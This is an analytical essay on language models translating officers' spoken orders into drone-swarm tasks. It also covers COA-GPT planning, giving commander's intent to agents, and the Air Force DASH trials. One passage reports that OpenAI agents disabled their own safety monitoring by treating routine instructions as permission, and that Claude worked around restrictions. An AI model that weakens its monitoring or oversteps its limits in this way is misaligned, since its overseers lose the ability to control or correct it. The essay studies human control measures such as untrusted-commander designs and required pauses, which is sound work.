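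| Names to map objects | "The bridge" becomes one entry in a map database | A language model can suggest entries, but the database should supply the coordinates |
| Limit checks | Software compares the task with battery life, no-fly areas and the officer's authority | Ordinary rule-based code |
| Assignment | Software picks the drones and their routes | An optimisation program |
| Read-back | The officer sees or hears the task and confirms it | A fixed template, filled in from the form |

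A language model suits the second stage because officers can phrase the same order in many ways. The limit checks need written rules, which give the same result each time. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) warns that a language model may make a swarm behave differently on identical inputs. The assignment stage resembles the weapon-target problem, except that it assigns drones to places to watch instead of weapons to targets.

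The read-back should also come from a template rather than a language model, because a template can print only what is in the form. A model asked to summarise the task might write a fluent sentence that matches the officer's words more closely than it matches the instructions the drones received.

*CommandSwarm* (2026) describes a working version of the early stages. The system turns speech into a behaviour tree, a structured plan that sets which action robots take under which conditions. The better of its two speech models took about four seconds per command in tests across nine European languages. A validator then rejects any output that is not in the required format, breaks the format's rules, leaves out part of the tree, or names an action the robots don't have. The last two checks matter because a tree can look plausible to a reader and still not run. But the validator checks only the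 tree's form, so it would pass a well-formed tree that sends the drones to the wrong bridge.

DIU's requirements seem to call for a similar design. The trade site AI Spectrum India reports that they include a universal command format, "platform playbooks" from which the software picks actions, and logs for later review.

### One order, two places

The bridge order leaves at least three things open. Suppose a river has a road bridge and a railway bridge four kilometres apart. The convoy will reach the road bridge at 14:00. Its 30 trucks are 100 metres apart and moving at 30 kilometres per hour, so they need about six minutes to cross. A few minutes before giving the order, the officer was discussing the railway bridge with a patrol.

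| What the order leaves open | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge? | The road bridge, because the convoy will cross it | The railway bridge, because the officer was just talking about it |
| When is the convoy clear? | When the last truck leaves the road bridge, at about 14:06 | When the last truck is 5 km past the river, at about 14:16 |
| What if cloud hides the bridge? | Fly lower | Hold position and alert the officer |

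At 14:03 one drone is above the trucks, and the other is four kilometres away watching an empty railway line. At 14:10 the first is on its way home and the second is still watching the line. Both translations fit the officer's sentence, and the officer may have had good reasons for wanting either.

A human pilot would probably have asked, "Which bridge?" An orchestrator can also prompt the officer to choose when more than one entry on the map fits. But with two bridges, three meanings of "clear" and three responses to cloud, this one sentence already has 18 possible translations. An officer who had to answer a question about each gap would be back to using the menus that Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants to get rid of. A reasonable compromise is to prompt the officer when the possible translations would send drones to different places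 and to use standing defaults for the rest, although whoever writes the defaults then decides part of every later order.

Two of DIU's sample orders contain the same kind of gap. Strachan quotes one in *Team Players*: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". If every position twenty kilometres from the vessel is within range of a radar, the drone must disobey one part of the order, and the officer has not said which. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions.

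The other tells vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Someone or something has to define "threat", which might mean any armed vehicle or any vehicle at all. If the group includes attack drones, that definition could determine what they attack.

This weakens a safeguard that several people involved in the contest favour. Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders and should not control what the drones do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting authority. But a model that only translates can still determine what counts as a threat. The restriction is still worth having, because a person can inspect a translation before the drones leave, which is much harder to do with choices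 a model makes in flight.

### What happened when language models commanded drones

Early results were poor. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best pairing of a language model and a vision model completed 40 percent of its simulated missions. The language models repeated commands or produced invalid ones, and the vision models missed objects or reported ones that weren't there. By October 2026, *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) had reported a system that turned one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. The system located the incident it was looking for in 95.7 percent of 255 simulated missions. The tasks differed, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough sign of progress.

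*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test, in which ten models flew a simulated drone using pictures from its camera. At each step, the model could move towards a point in the picture, turn, pause to think, or declare that it had arrived. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64 percent of runs. Its success rate was 87.5 percent when the target stood still in plain view, but 47.5 percent when it had to find and follow a moving target.

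Slow responses caused much of that drop. Gemini took 3.5 seconds per step, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres per hour to travel nearly 50 metres. GPT-5 took 1.4 seconds and succeeded 65 percent of the time on the same task. Small models often reached the target without declaring it. One came close enough in 63 percent of runs but succeeded in only 21 percent. A very small model that Park and colleagues had trained for the job beat the leading models on a real drone, even though it succeeded in just 31 percent of simulated runs.

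They also gave each model four drones, first to fly directly and then to command through four sub-agents, each of which flew one drone.

| Model | Success when flying all four drones | Success when commanding sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 60% |

This gives some support to the officials who want general-purpose models limited to relaying orders, although the sub-agents in the test were also AI models. The success rates also don't account for false declarations of arrival, an error that matters in targeting. A run counted as a success if any drone declared arrival at the right place, even if others declared arrival at the wrong one. In a test with four corridors and one correct sign, a commander could pass by sending a drone down each corridor and having all four declare arrival. In a search for a missile launcher,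 three of those declarations would be false identifications.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, tested the limit checks. They treated the language model as an "untrusted commander" and sent its commands through a separate server, which checked each one, used a confirmation step and enforced a boundary that the model could not change. In more than 1,000 simulated flights, eight of eleven models completed at least 90 percent of the benchmark's flying missions. No aircraft left the permitted area in 110 trials of the boundary.

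The models did worse on longer missions. A scripted program with no language model completed a 37.8-minute mission, but when models supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attributed part of the trouble with multi-step missions to their own tools, which tracked only the current leg but reported its status as that of the whole mission. The models acted on those reports. With the bridge order, a similar fault might end the watch as soon as the drone arrived, while the convoy was still on the road.

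The boundary result is reassuring about drones entering prohibited areas, but it would not help with the two bridges, since both could easily lie inside the permitted area. Only someone who knows what the officer meant, most obviously the officer, can catch that mistake.

### Approving the sentence, the task or the flight path

An orchestrator could show the officer the written sentence, the structured task or a predicted flight path on a map for confirmation, and each exposes different errors.

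| Error | In the sentence | In the structured task | On the flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software heard "ridge" instead of "bridge" | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| It chose the wrong bridge | Hidden | Visible if the officer recognises the map entry | Visible |
| It misunderstood "clear" | Hidden | Visible | Hidden, unless the map shows when the watch ends |
| It chose the wrong response to cloud | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |

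Having the officer confirm the sentence is quickest, but it checks little more than whether the software heard the officer correctly. The software could also translate the sentence again afterwards and get a different result. The drones should therefore carry out a saved task that the officer has approved.

The structured task contains the most information, but a person can easily approve a field that reads "object: BR-0417" without knowing which bridge it is. A line on a map makes the wrong bridge obvious. The best screen for this order would probably show the path, with two short sentences underneath on when the watch ends and what the drone will do if it loses sight of the bridge. This is a judgement from the example, because none of these experiments measured how well people catch such errors. A user study planned as the next step for *UAV-SwarmAgent* will measure error detection, planning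 time and workload.

A flight path is much less useful for checking a conditional order. When the officer approves "hold position unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", the map shows stationary drones. What they do later depends on how the software defined "threat", so the officer needs to see that definition and what the drones will do if a threat crosses the line.

The officer may not get a second chance to object, because communications with the drones may drop out. NDTV paraphrases a person familiar with Anthropic's bid as saying the company thought the contest did not cross its line on autonomous weapons, partly because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. Donovan likewise wants the human to have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why" at all times. But DIU's guidance requires the software to work when communications are intermittent, and perhaps eventually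 with no connection to the cloud. It also requires the display to show the state of the link realistically, to prevent "false assumptions of control".

A realistic display can tell an officer that jamming has cut the link, but the officer still can't call the drones back. The last decision point was the confirmation before the link failed. The form therefore needs another field for what the drones do when they lose contact. For attack drones, the safest default is to hold fire and return.

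## COA-GPT and commander's intent as an instruction to software

An attack drone that loses contact should hold its fire and return, but the US Army expects a human subordinate who loses contact to carry on. Under mission command, officers learn what their commander wants to achieve and decide for themselves how. The Army Research Laboratory has built COA-GPT, which turns a mission into a plan with a command for every unit. Some officers want to go further and give machines the commander's intent, so the machines can adapt when the plan fails.

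### Mission command

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reformers after Napoleon's victory at Jena, who saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The manual describes commander's intent as a short statement that may have three parts. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as control a piece of ground. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation ends. An invented example might read:

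*Keep the enemy brigade west of the river until noon tomorrow, so that our division has time to prepare its defences on the east bank. Destroy the road bridge by 18:00. At noon the brigade is still on the west bank and the division is ready to fight.*

According to the manual, a statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The commander then issues mission orders, which give each unit a result to achieve and leave the method to the unit. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, then act within the intent and report when they can. The Army calls this disciplined initiative and requires it.

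A lieutenant can act on such a short paragraph because most of the instructions are elsewhere. Officers share a doctrine and a professional vocabulary, and mission orders should leave out anything that standing procedures already cover. A lieutenant also knows limits that nobody has stated, such as not destroying a bridge while refugees are crossing it. Some of these limits come from the law of war and some from having worked for this commander. The duty to report gives the commander a chance to correct a lieutenant who has misread the situation.

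Trust determines how much freedom the lieutenant gets. The U.S. Army warns that there are few shortcuts to building trust, and says that commanders delegate more to people whose competence they have seen. Commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

The manual's example from the American Civil War shows how a commander can check that a subordinate has understood. In April 1864, General Grant told General Sherman to break up Johnston's army and left the method to him, but asked to see his plan early. Sherman sent it within a week. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, a point missing from the passage of Grant's letter that the Army quotes. Sherman's reply showed Grant both what he would do and that he understood why, whereas a drone's read-back confirms only what the software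 will do.

### How COA-GPT makes a plan

A course of action, or COA, is one proposed plan for meeting an objective with given forces. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a system that drafts such plans with OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It works in five steps:

1. The staff enter a mission objective, a description of the terrain, and a list of friendly and enemy units with their types and coordinates. One version also takes a satellite image with the units marked on it.
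2. The software adds standing instructions and short extracts from doctrine, such as the names of the basic forms of attack and defence.
3. The model returns a named plan with a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. A unit can either move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit.
4. The software draws the plan on a map. The user types a correction and the model rewrites the plan, as often as needed.
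5. Once the commander approves, the software simulates the battle and reports the score and the losses on each side.

A first draft takes seconds, and a final plan takes a few minutes, including the user's time.

The prompts printed in the paper include a mission objective but no separate statement of intent. The mission is to move friendly forces across a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The prompts don't explain why that objective matters or how many losses are acceptable.

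### What the StarCraft test measured

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, including tanks, infantry and aircraft, faced 17 enemy units across a river with four bridges. The enemy defended fixed positions, except for one aircraft on a set patrol. A side gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each of its own units destroyed.

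The researchers compared COA-GPT with a human expert, who played 15 times with a mouse and keyboard, and with four programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The best published method of training such programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles. For each version of COA-GPT, they generated five plans and simulated each one ten times.

Without human feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than all four programs. The version that also used an image matched them at first and passed them after feedback. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 percent below the human expert, a strong result for a general-purpose model with no training on the scenario. However, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Its units kept their first commands for the whole battle, which left no room for disciplined initiative, while the expert and the trained programs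 could keep adjusting. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this difference explains the heavier losses.

The score also leaves out much of what an intent statement is for. Suppose two plans get the same number of units across the river. One destroys 12 enemy units and loses 4, and the other destroys 8 and loses none. Both earn 80 points from the fighting, but a commander who needs the same force tomorrow would prefer the second. As the paper describes the scoring, a side also gets no points for reaching the objective it was told to seize.

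The human feedback was the same two messages each time. The first told COA-GPT to send both friendly aircraft against the enemy aircraft. The second told it which unit should control one of the bridges, and to split most of the other units into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery. The researchers present the revised plans as evidence that COA-GPT followed the commander's intent, but the messages specify a method, which a mission order is supposed to avoid. The revised plans show that the model could carry out detailed corrections, and some of the higher score after feedback is probably due to the person who wrote those corrections.

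Officers who have tried other language models for planning have been less impressed. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, says the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are bad at developing courses of action. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments at the US Army War College in doubting that language models suit planning for larger operations. COA-GPT's test does little to answer Bell, because the written terrain description consisted of a river and four bridges. But models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and both the doubts and the StarCraft scores may be out of date. (The US Air Force has since measured the speed and validity of machine-made plans in its DASH trials.)

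### Drawing on a shared map

The laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the aim as cutting planning time from days or hours to seconds. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, said a major scientific hurdle is communicating intent to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems.

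One of the laboratory's answers is a map that leaders at several headquarters can draw on to direct AI agents. The company Hyssos Tech helped develop the interface. If an arrow points to the wrong bridge, the mistake is easy to spot, and a second headquarters can object. But the arrow does not explain why a bridge matters, so a drawing by itself probably helps an agent more with the key tasks than with the purpose.

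The Army's account, published during the exercise, includes no results. The laboratory says it wants to study how such tools change planning staffs' work. It would also be useful to know how often the agents carried out what the officers meant, as opposed to what they drew.

### Can intent specify an agent's task?

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, an intelligence officer at the Army Cyber Institute, makes the case for giving intent to drones in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and rigid mission plans fail when the situation changes. The Army already has a way to guide people in those conditions, so he proposes adapting it for machines. The full argument needs four premises:

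1. A commander can put what matters into a purpose, some key tasks and an end state.
2. Software can turn that statement into tasks without losing what matters.
3. An agent can recognise when a task no longer serves the purpose, and choose another that does.
4. The agent will respect limits that the statement leaves out.

The first premise is true for human readers only because they bring so much knowledge to the paragraph. The fourth premise matters more when a commander writes less.

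Corbett offers most support for the second. He considers key tasks the part of intent that translates most easily into machine instructions. In his example, a unit sends drones to look for enemy equipment on a ranked list, and jamming cuts them off. Each drone then falls back on stored tasks. It visits the suspect areas in order, compares its camera images with the list and works out the coordinates of any match. It then flies back towards its operator until it can report the coordinates. This seems feasible, although Corbett notes that no single military drone yet combines all the necessary parts.

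However, the drone in his example never uses the purpose. Its tasks and fallback are set before launch, much like an artillery staff's stored guidance. If the enemy equipment stopped mattering an hour into the flight, the drone would keep looking for it. The example shows that software can carry out key tasks without a link, but it does not test the third premise.

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* rejects that premise, arguing that these systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent. That seems too sweeping for current language models. Given the example order and a report that the enemy brigade has turned towards a ford, a good model would probably point out that destroying the bridge no longer helps. It is harder to know how often a model would miss this or see a change of plan where there was none.

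The fourth premise is the weakest. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

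None of these incidents happened in a military system, and a handful cannot show how common the behaviour is. But both companies build leading models and had strong reasons to prevent it. An instruction to keep a brigade west of a river "until noon tomorrow" encourages an agent to keep trying, and if the agent wrongly believes the instruction permits an action, it could do far more harm than in a software repair. Stating the limit may not be enough to prevent this, since OpenAI's agents considered the safeguards before weakening them.

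A human subordinate can also misread an order as permission, but the commander has usually watched that person work and can expect to have the same person tomorrow. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), and asked whether it was compatible with moving choices from people to algorithms. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, a commander might have only weeks to learn how an agent behaves before its model changes.

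### When the task and the purpose diverge

Suppose an agent receives the example order and control of several attack drones. At 16:00, a report arrives that the enemy brigade has turned north towards a ford. Refugees are now filling the road bridge. The order still requires the agent to destroy the bridge by 18:00, but the order's purpose is to stop the brigade, which may no longer need the bridge. The report could be wrong, because the enemy may have sent only a few vehicles north as a feint.

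| Agent | If the brigade is going to the ford | If the move is a feint |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the words | Hits the refugees, and the brigade crosses anyway | Stops the brigade, but hits the refugees |
| Infers the purpose | Stops the brigade at the ford | Guards the wrong crossing, and the brigade uses the bridge |
| Stops to ask | Probably right, if an answer comes in time | The same |

An agent that follows the literal wording of the order is the most predictable of the three. An officer who remembers the order knows what the agent will do and can cancel the strike if the link works. But this agent is also the worst in this case, because it harms the refugees whether or not the report is true.

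The agent that infers the purpose does best if the report is true, but an enemy commander who learns that such agents abandon tasks when the situation seems to change has a reason to fake changes. The agent may also choose a method its own commander would never accept. It might open a dam upstream to flood the ford and keep the brigade on the west bank, which would also flood the farms around the ford. The example intent does not forbid this.

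The agent that asks needs a working link to the officer. If there is a 70 percent chance that the report is true, the agent that infers the purpose stops the brigade 70 percent of the time, and the one that follows the words stops it 30 percent of the time. An officer who can call a patrol near the ford might choose the right crossing 95 percent of the time. If the officer's answer arrives in time in 80 percent of cases, asking stops the brigade 76 percent of the time. If jamming cuts that 80 percent to 50, asking stops it only about 48 percent of the time. With these invented figures, asking works better than inferring only if at least 74 percent of answers arrive in time.

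That calculation measures only whether the brigade stays west of the river. It leaves out the refugees, whom the agent that asks does not hit while it waits, and the harm the division might suffer if the brigade got across. The commander has to decide how to weigh harm to the refugees against harm to the division, and the example intent contains nothing about that decision.

A good lieutenant would probably combine the second and third approaches by holding fire on the bridge, sending someone to look at the ford and calling headquarters. An agent could do the same using a drone, because sending one to the ford is easy to undo. The U.S. Army encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do and then go ahead unless the commander refuses. This rule would be reasonable for the drone's flight but not for a strike, because if jamming blocked the commander's refusal, the agent would take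 the silence as consent.

### Hard limits and required pauses

Supporters of using intent can reply that it need not be the only control. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes embedding commander's intent in AI systems together with operational constraints and governance rules, instead of relying on occasional human intervention. Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, proposes a stricter arrangement in another Modern War Institute article. A mechanism outside the model would decide whether each action was authorised, so that nobody could bypass it by persuading the model. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a set time and abort if no authorisation came. Actions that could do more harm would require more human involvement.

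This reverses the Army's rule for people. Under Army doctrine, subordinates who are unsure whether to contact the commander or act on a fleeting opportunity should act, so long as they stay within the intent, whereas Oktenli's system would stop. The difference is justified, at least for irreversible actions, as long as commanders have much less reason to trust an agent's judgement than a trained officer's.

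A hard limit would prevent some of the dangers at the river. A rule against attacking dams would prevent the flood however well the agent argued for the attack. The boundary that kept drones inside their permitted area in Ramos Silva and Burke's trials worked in a similar way. A computer can run such a check in a fraction of a second, but the rule would also block the rare exception that a commander might have approved. A rule against striking a bridge with refugees on it is harder to enforce, because a sensor first has to identify the refugees.

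Oktenli warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm that a check on each step will miss. His proposal only partly solves this. He would let agents collect more sensor data on their own because the stakes are low and the action is reversible. But sending the drone to the quarry was such a step, and a pause before the strike would have come after the farm had disappeared from the file.

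Pauses also cause most of the delay. If an agent needs 20 seconds to prepare an attack and an officer then takes two minutes to review it, the process takes seven times as long. With three such reviews, it takes 19 times as long. That hardly matters when commanders have hours to plan, and the few minutes COA-GPT needs for a final plan already include a person's corrections. But if a launcher will drive away in three minutes, there might be time for only one review.

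The delay grows when several agents share an officer. At two minutes each, the officer can review 30 requests an hour. If 40 arrive and any left unanswered are aborted, at least ten attacks an hour will not happen, even if they are sound. The officer could keep up by spending ninety seconds on each, but that was too little time to find the flaw in the quarry file. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) gives the Army's goal as human decisions "at machine speed". To get closer to that goal, a command has to use fewer pauses, assign more officers or accept some lost targets.

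Oktenli argues that such controls make speed possible, since commanders will not use agents they cannot restrain. The controls plausibly affect whether commanders use an agent at all, but they do not shorten each pause.

A command could avoid some pauses by writing down the condition that makes each task worth doing. The example order could include "only if the brigade is within ten kilometres of the bridge". Ordinary software could check the brigade's latest reported position just before the strike and alert an officer if the condition failed or the report was too old. The agent would not have to infer the purpose, and the software would interrupt the officer only when the reason for the task was in doubt. A convincing feint could still trigger an alert, because the check depends on the position report, but an officer would then decide what to make of the report.

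## The US Air Force's DASH trials of machine-made attack options

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials comparing planning software with working military crews, rather than with one expert at a computer game, as COA-GPT's developers had done. The trials were called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Most of the crew members were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets during an operation. The Air Force held the trials at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allies could easily take part.

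Each trial covered one kind of decision. An Air Force model divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains how the three decisions in the trials follow one another.

| Trial | Question for the software | Software teams | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | What could we do about this object? | Four companies and one military team | US and Canadian |
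| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which weapon system suits this target best? | Six companies and one military team | US |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | What series of actions, with what support, would carry out the task? | Six companies and one military team | US, Canadian and British |

### DASH-1

The software in DASH-1 had to recommend actions that were possible, permissible and desirable, such as striking an enemy or resupplying a friendly unit. Crews first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on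 par with human error".

These figures imply that the software produced fewer than 1.5 times as many valid solutions per problem as the crews did, so much of the gain came from attempting problems the crews had no time for. The crews had also practised on a similar scenario by the time they used the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain, but the Air Force could have checked by having half the crews use the software first.

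### DASH-2

In DASH-2, crews planned attacks on targets in enemy territory. For each target, the software produced a ranked list of available weapon systems, often with reasons for the ranking. The choices included Navy destroyers, Army missile batteries, and space and cyber capabilities, which many crew members had never worked with.

The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials. He said people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is 400 times as many plans per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, said the software made recommendations sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions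 during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A sixteen-fold gain would cut 16 minutes to one minute rather than eight seconds, so Ohlund's figure may include the time a person took to choose, or may be an average across tools.

The counts of options also differ. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, compared with the general's ten. A "solution" may have been a single match between a weapon and a target, while a course of action may have been a fuller plan.

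Henley also wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but General Claude said that some of its plans were not completely viable. Both statements can be true, because people also make bad plans. At the same error rate, though, software that makes more plans will make more bad ones. If 30 percent of plans from either source fail, three human plans will include about one bad one, and 300 machine-made plans will include about 90.

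The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when its sensor may not detect the target. An officer could easily miss this in an otherwise sensible plan.

One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. If so, one fault caused over two thirds of the tool's invalid recommendations. Developers can correct such a fault with one fix, but until they find it, a list of ten options may be a much weaker safeguard than it seems. If each option had an independent 30 percent chance of being invalid, all ten would be invalid about six times in a million, but all ten could fail on the same cloudy day if the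 software does not account for cloud and ranks infrared weapons highest.

### DASH-3

Ohlund said that in DASH-3 the software could plan routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best system's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that only 48 percent of their options met that standard.

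Ohlund himself gave several reasons not to conclude that software generally outperforms people. The problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift, well outside most of the crews' training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages beforehand, then work under deliberate time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The software received the same briefing, but the company behind the best system had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports these details and Ohlund's statement that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

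The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each get 80 percent of their plans right on average, and judges score 20 plans from each, the top score will average about 91 percent through luck alone. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but the average tool may have done much worse than 97 percent and the best crew much better than 48. The Air Force published neither figure. It would presumably buy the best tool, so that tool's score is still useful, provided the tool does as well on new problems.

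The result is weak evidence that developers had fixed the error involving infrared weapons, because the simulation could not fully include weather. The organisers introduced weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

### How the Air Force judged validity, and what the tools were

The public accounts of the three trials don't explain who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. In DASH-1, the software's recommendations had to respect constraints such as the rules of engagement and the time available. The Air Force did not define "viability and tactical validity" for DASH-3. It also did not report how many plans each percentage was based on or how serious the failures were, so a plan that wastes fuel may count the same as one that gets a crew killed.

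Such software has been tested more openly before. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that compared an Army planning program called CADET with human planners. It likens the experiment to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, and reports that CADET did about as well as the people.

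In DASH-2, the software started from a target that somebody had already identified. It could therefore have scored 100 percent for valid plans while matching suitable weapons to the wrong target, such as a building mistaken for a headquarters.

The Air Force did not disclose the companies' names or which tools used language models. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH-1 tools as "agentic". One company, Raft, identified itself and said its platform combined agents with "limited and large language models", according to Defense and Munitions. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH-3 and would stay alert to the risk, particularly with language models. That suggests some teams used language models, but the system that scored 97 percent could have been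 an ordinary optimisation program, so its score is weak evidence on whether language models can plan an attack.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions in a larger trial called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different companies, and an "orchestrator" program from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them.

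Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That is about ten minutes each. This is one officer's account, and his team had also had a week's practice, but it probably shows the benefit to a crew better than the 400-fold figure does. If the software still produced a plan in under a minute, people spent most of the ten minutes reading, choosing and correcting.

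The Air Force has not published validity rates for MASH. In July Ohlund said analysis was still under way but early trends showed a significant acceleration, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. In another DASH trial that followed that month, a Space Force officer led the crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or validity figures for that trial. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more like war, but plans for them are harder to score as valid or invalid.

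### Checking 6,000 options

In DASH-2, two software tools produced 6,000 options for 20 problems in an hour. If 30 percent were invalid, that would be 1,800 bad options. At 3 percent, the rate for the best system in DASH-3, it would be 180. These figures are only illustrative, because the 30 percent rate may belong to a different DASH-2 tool, and DASH-3 involved different tasks and probably different tools.

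The table assumes that an officer needs two minutes to check an option, catches 80 percent of the invalid ones and never rejects a valid one.

| | 30% invalid | 3% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid options among 6,000 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Invalid options per problem | 90 | 9 |
| Time to check all 6,000 | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Options checked if the officer takes the first that passes | 26 | 20 |
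| Invalid plans accepted across the 20 problems | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Finding every bad option takes just as long with better software, because the officer still has to read all 6,000. But a crew needs only one good plan per problem, so an officer who reads each list from the top and stops at the first option that passes can finish all 20 problems in about 53 minutes at the higher error rate.

The software's accuracy matters more than the officer's diligence in this example. An officer who trusted the better software enough to stop checking its plans would accept about 0.6 invalid ones, fewer than the 1.6 that a careful officer would accept from the worse software. However, officers who no longer make plans themselves may lose the skill to spot bad ones, and would then catch less than the 80 percent assumed here.

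Two minutes is also optimistic for a complicated plan. CADET took about 20 seconds to turn a commander's sketch into as many as 500 detailed actions for a large Army unit. Kott and colleagues report that users then typically needed 5 to 30 minutes to review and correct the result. The whole process was still much faster than the two to eight hours a staff would need by hand, but human review and correction took more than 90 percent of the time that remained.

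### Who decides which options the officer reads

An officer who checks 26 of 6,000 options sees fewer than one in 200. With a ranked list, whoever writes the ranking rule makes much of the choice about which possibilities to consider in detail, a choice people make themselves when they draw up the plans.

An officer might have three options for dealing with an enemy radar beside a village. A destroyer could hit it with a missile in 6 minutes, with an expected three civilian casualties. A fighter could bomb it in 15 minutes, with one expected casualty. An aircraft that jams radar could arrive in 25 minutes and blind it for long enough without hurting anybody. The officer can compare these and weigh the delay against the harm. But if there were 300 options, 100 of them might be the same missile attack with different ships, routes and launch times. If the software ranked them by speed, missile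 attacks would fill the first several pages and the officer might never reach the jamming aircraft. A validity rate would not reveal the problem, because every option could be valid.

Ohlund said the DASH-2 tools could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Someone has to turn that intent into a score, which includes deciding how many minutes of delay to accept to spare one civilian. The officer using the tools may not know how the score works. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's model of decisions, told DefenseScoop that the software would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent" to the operator, apparently meaning out of sight.

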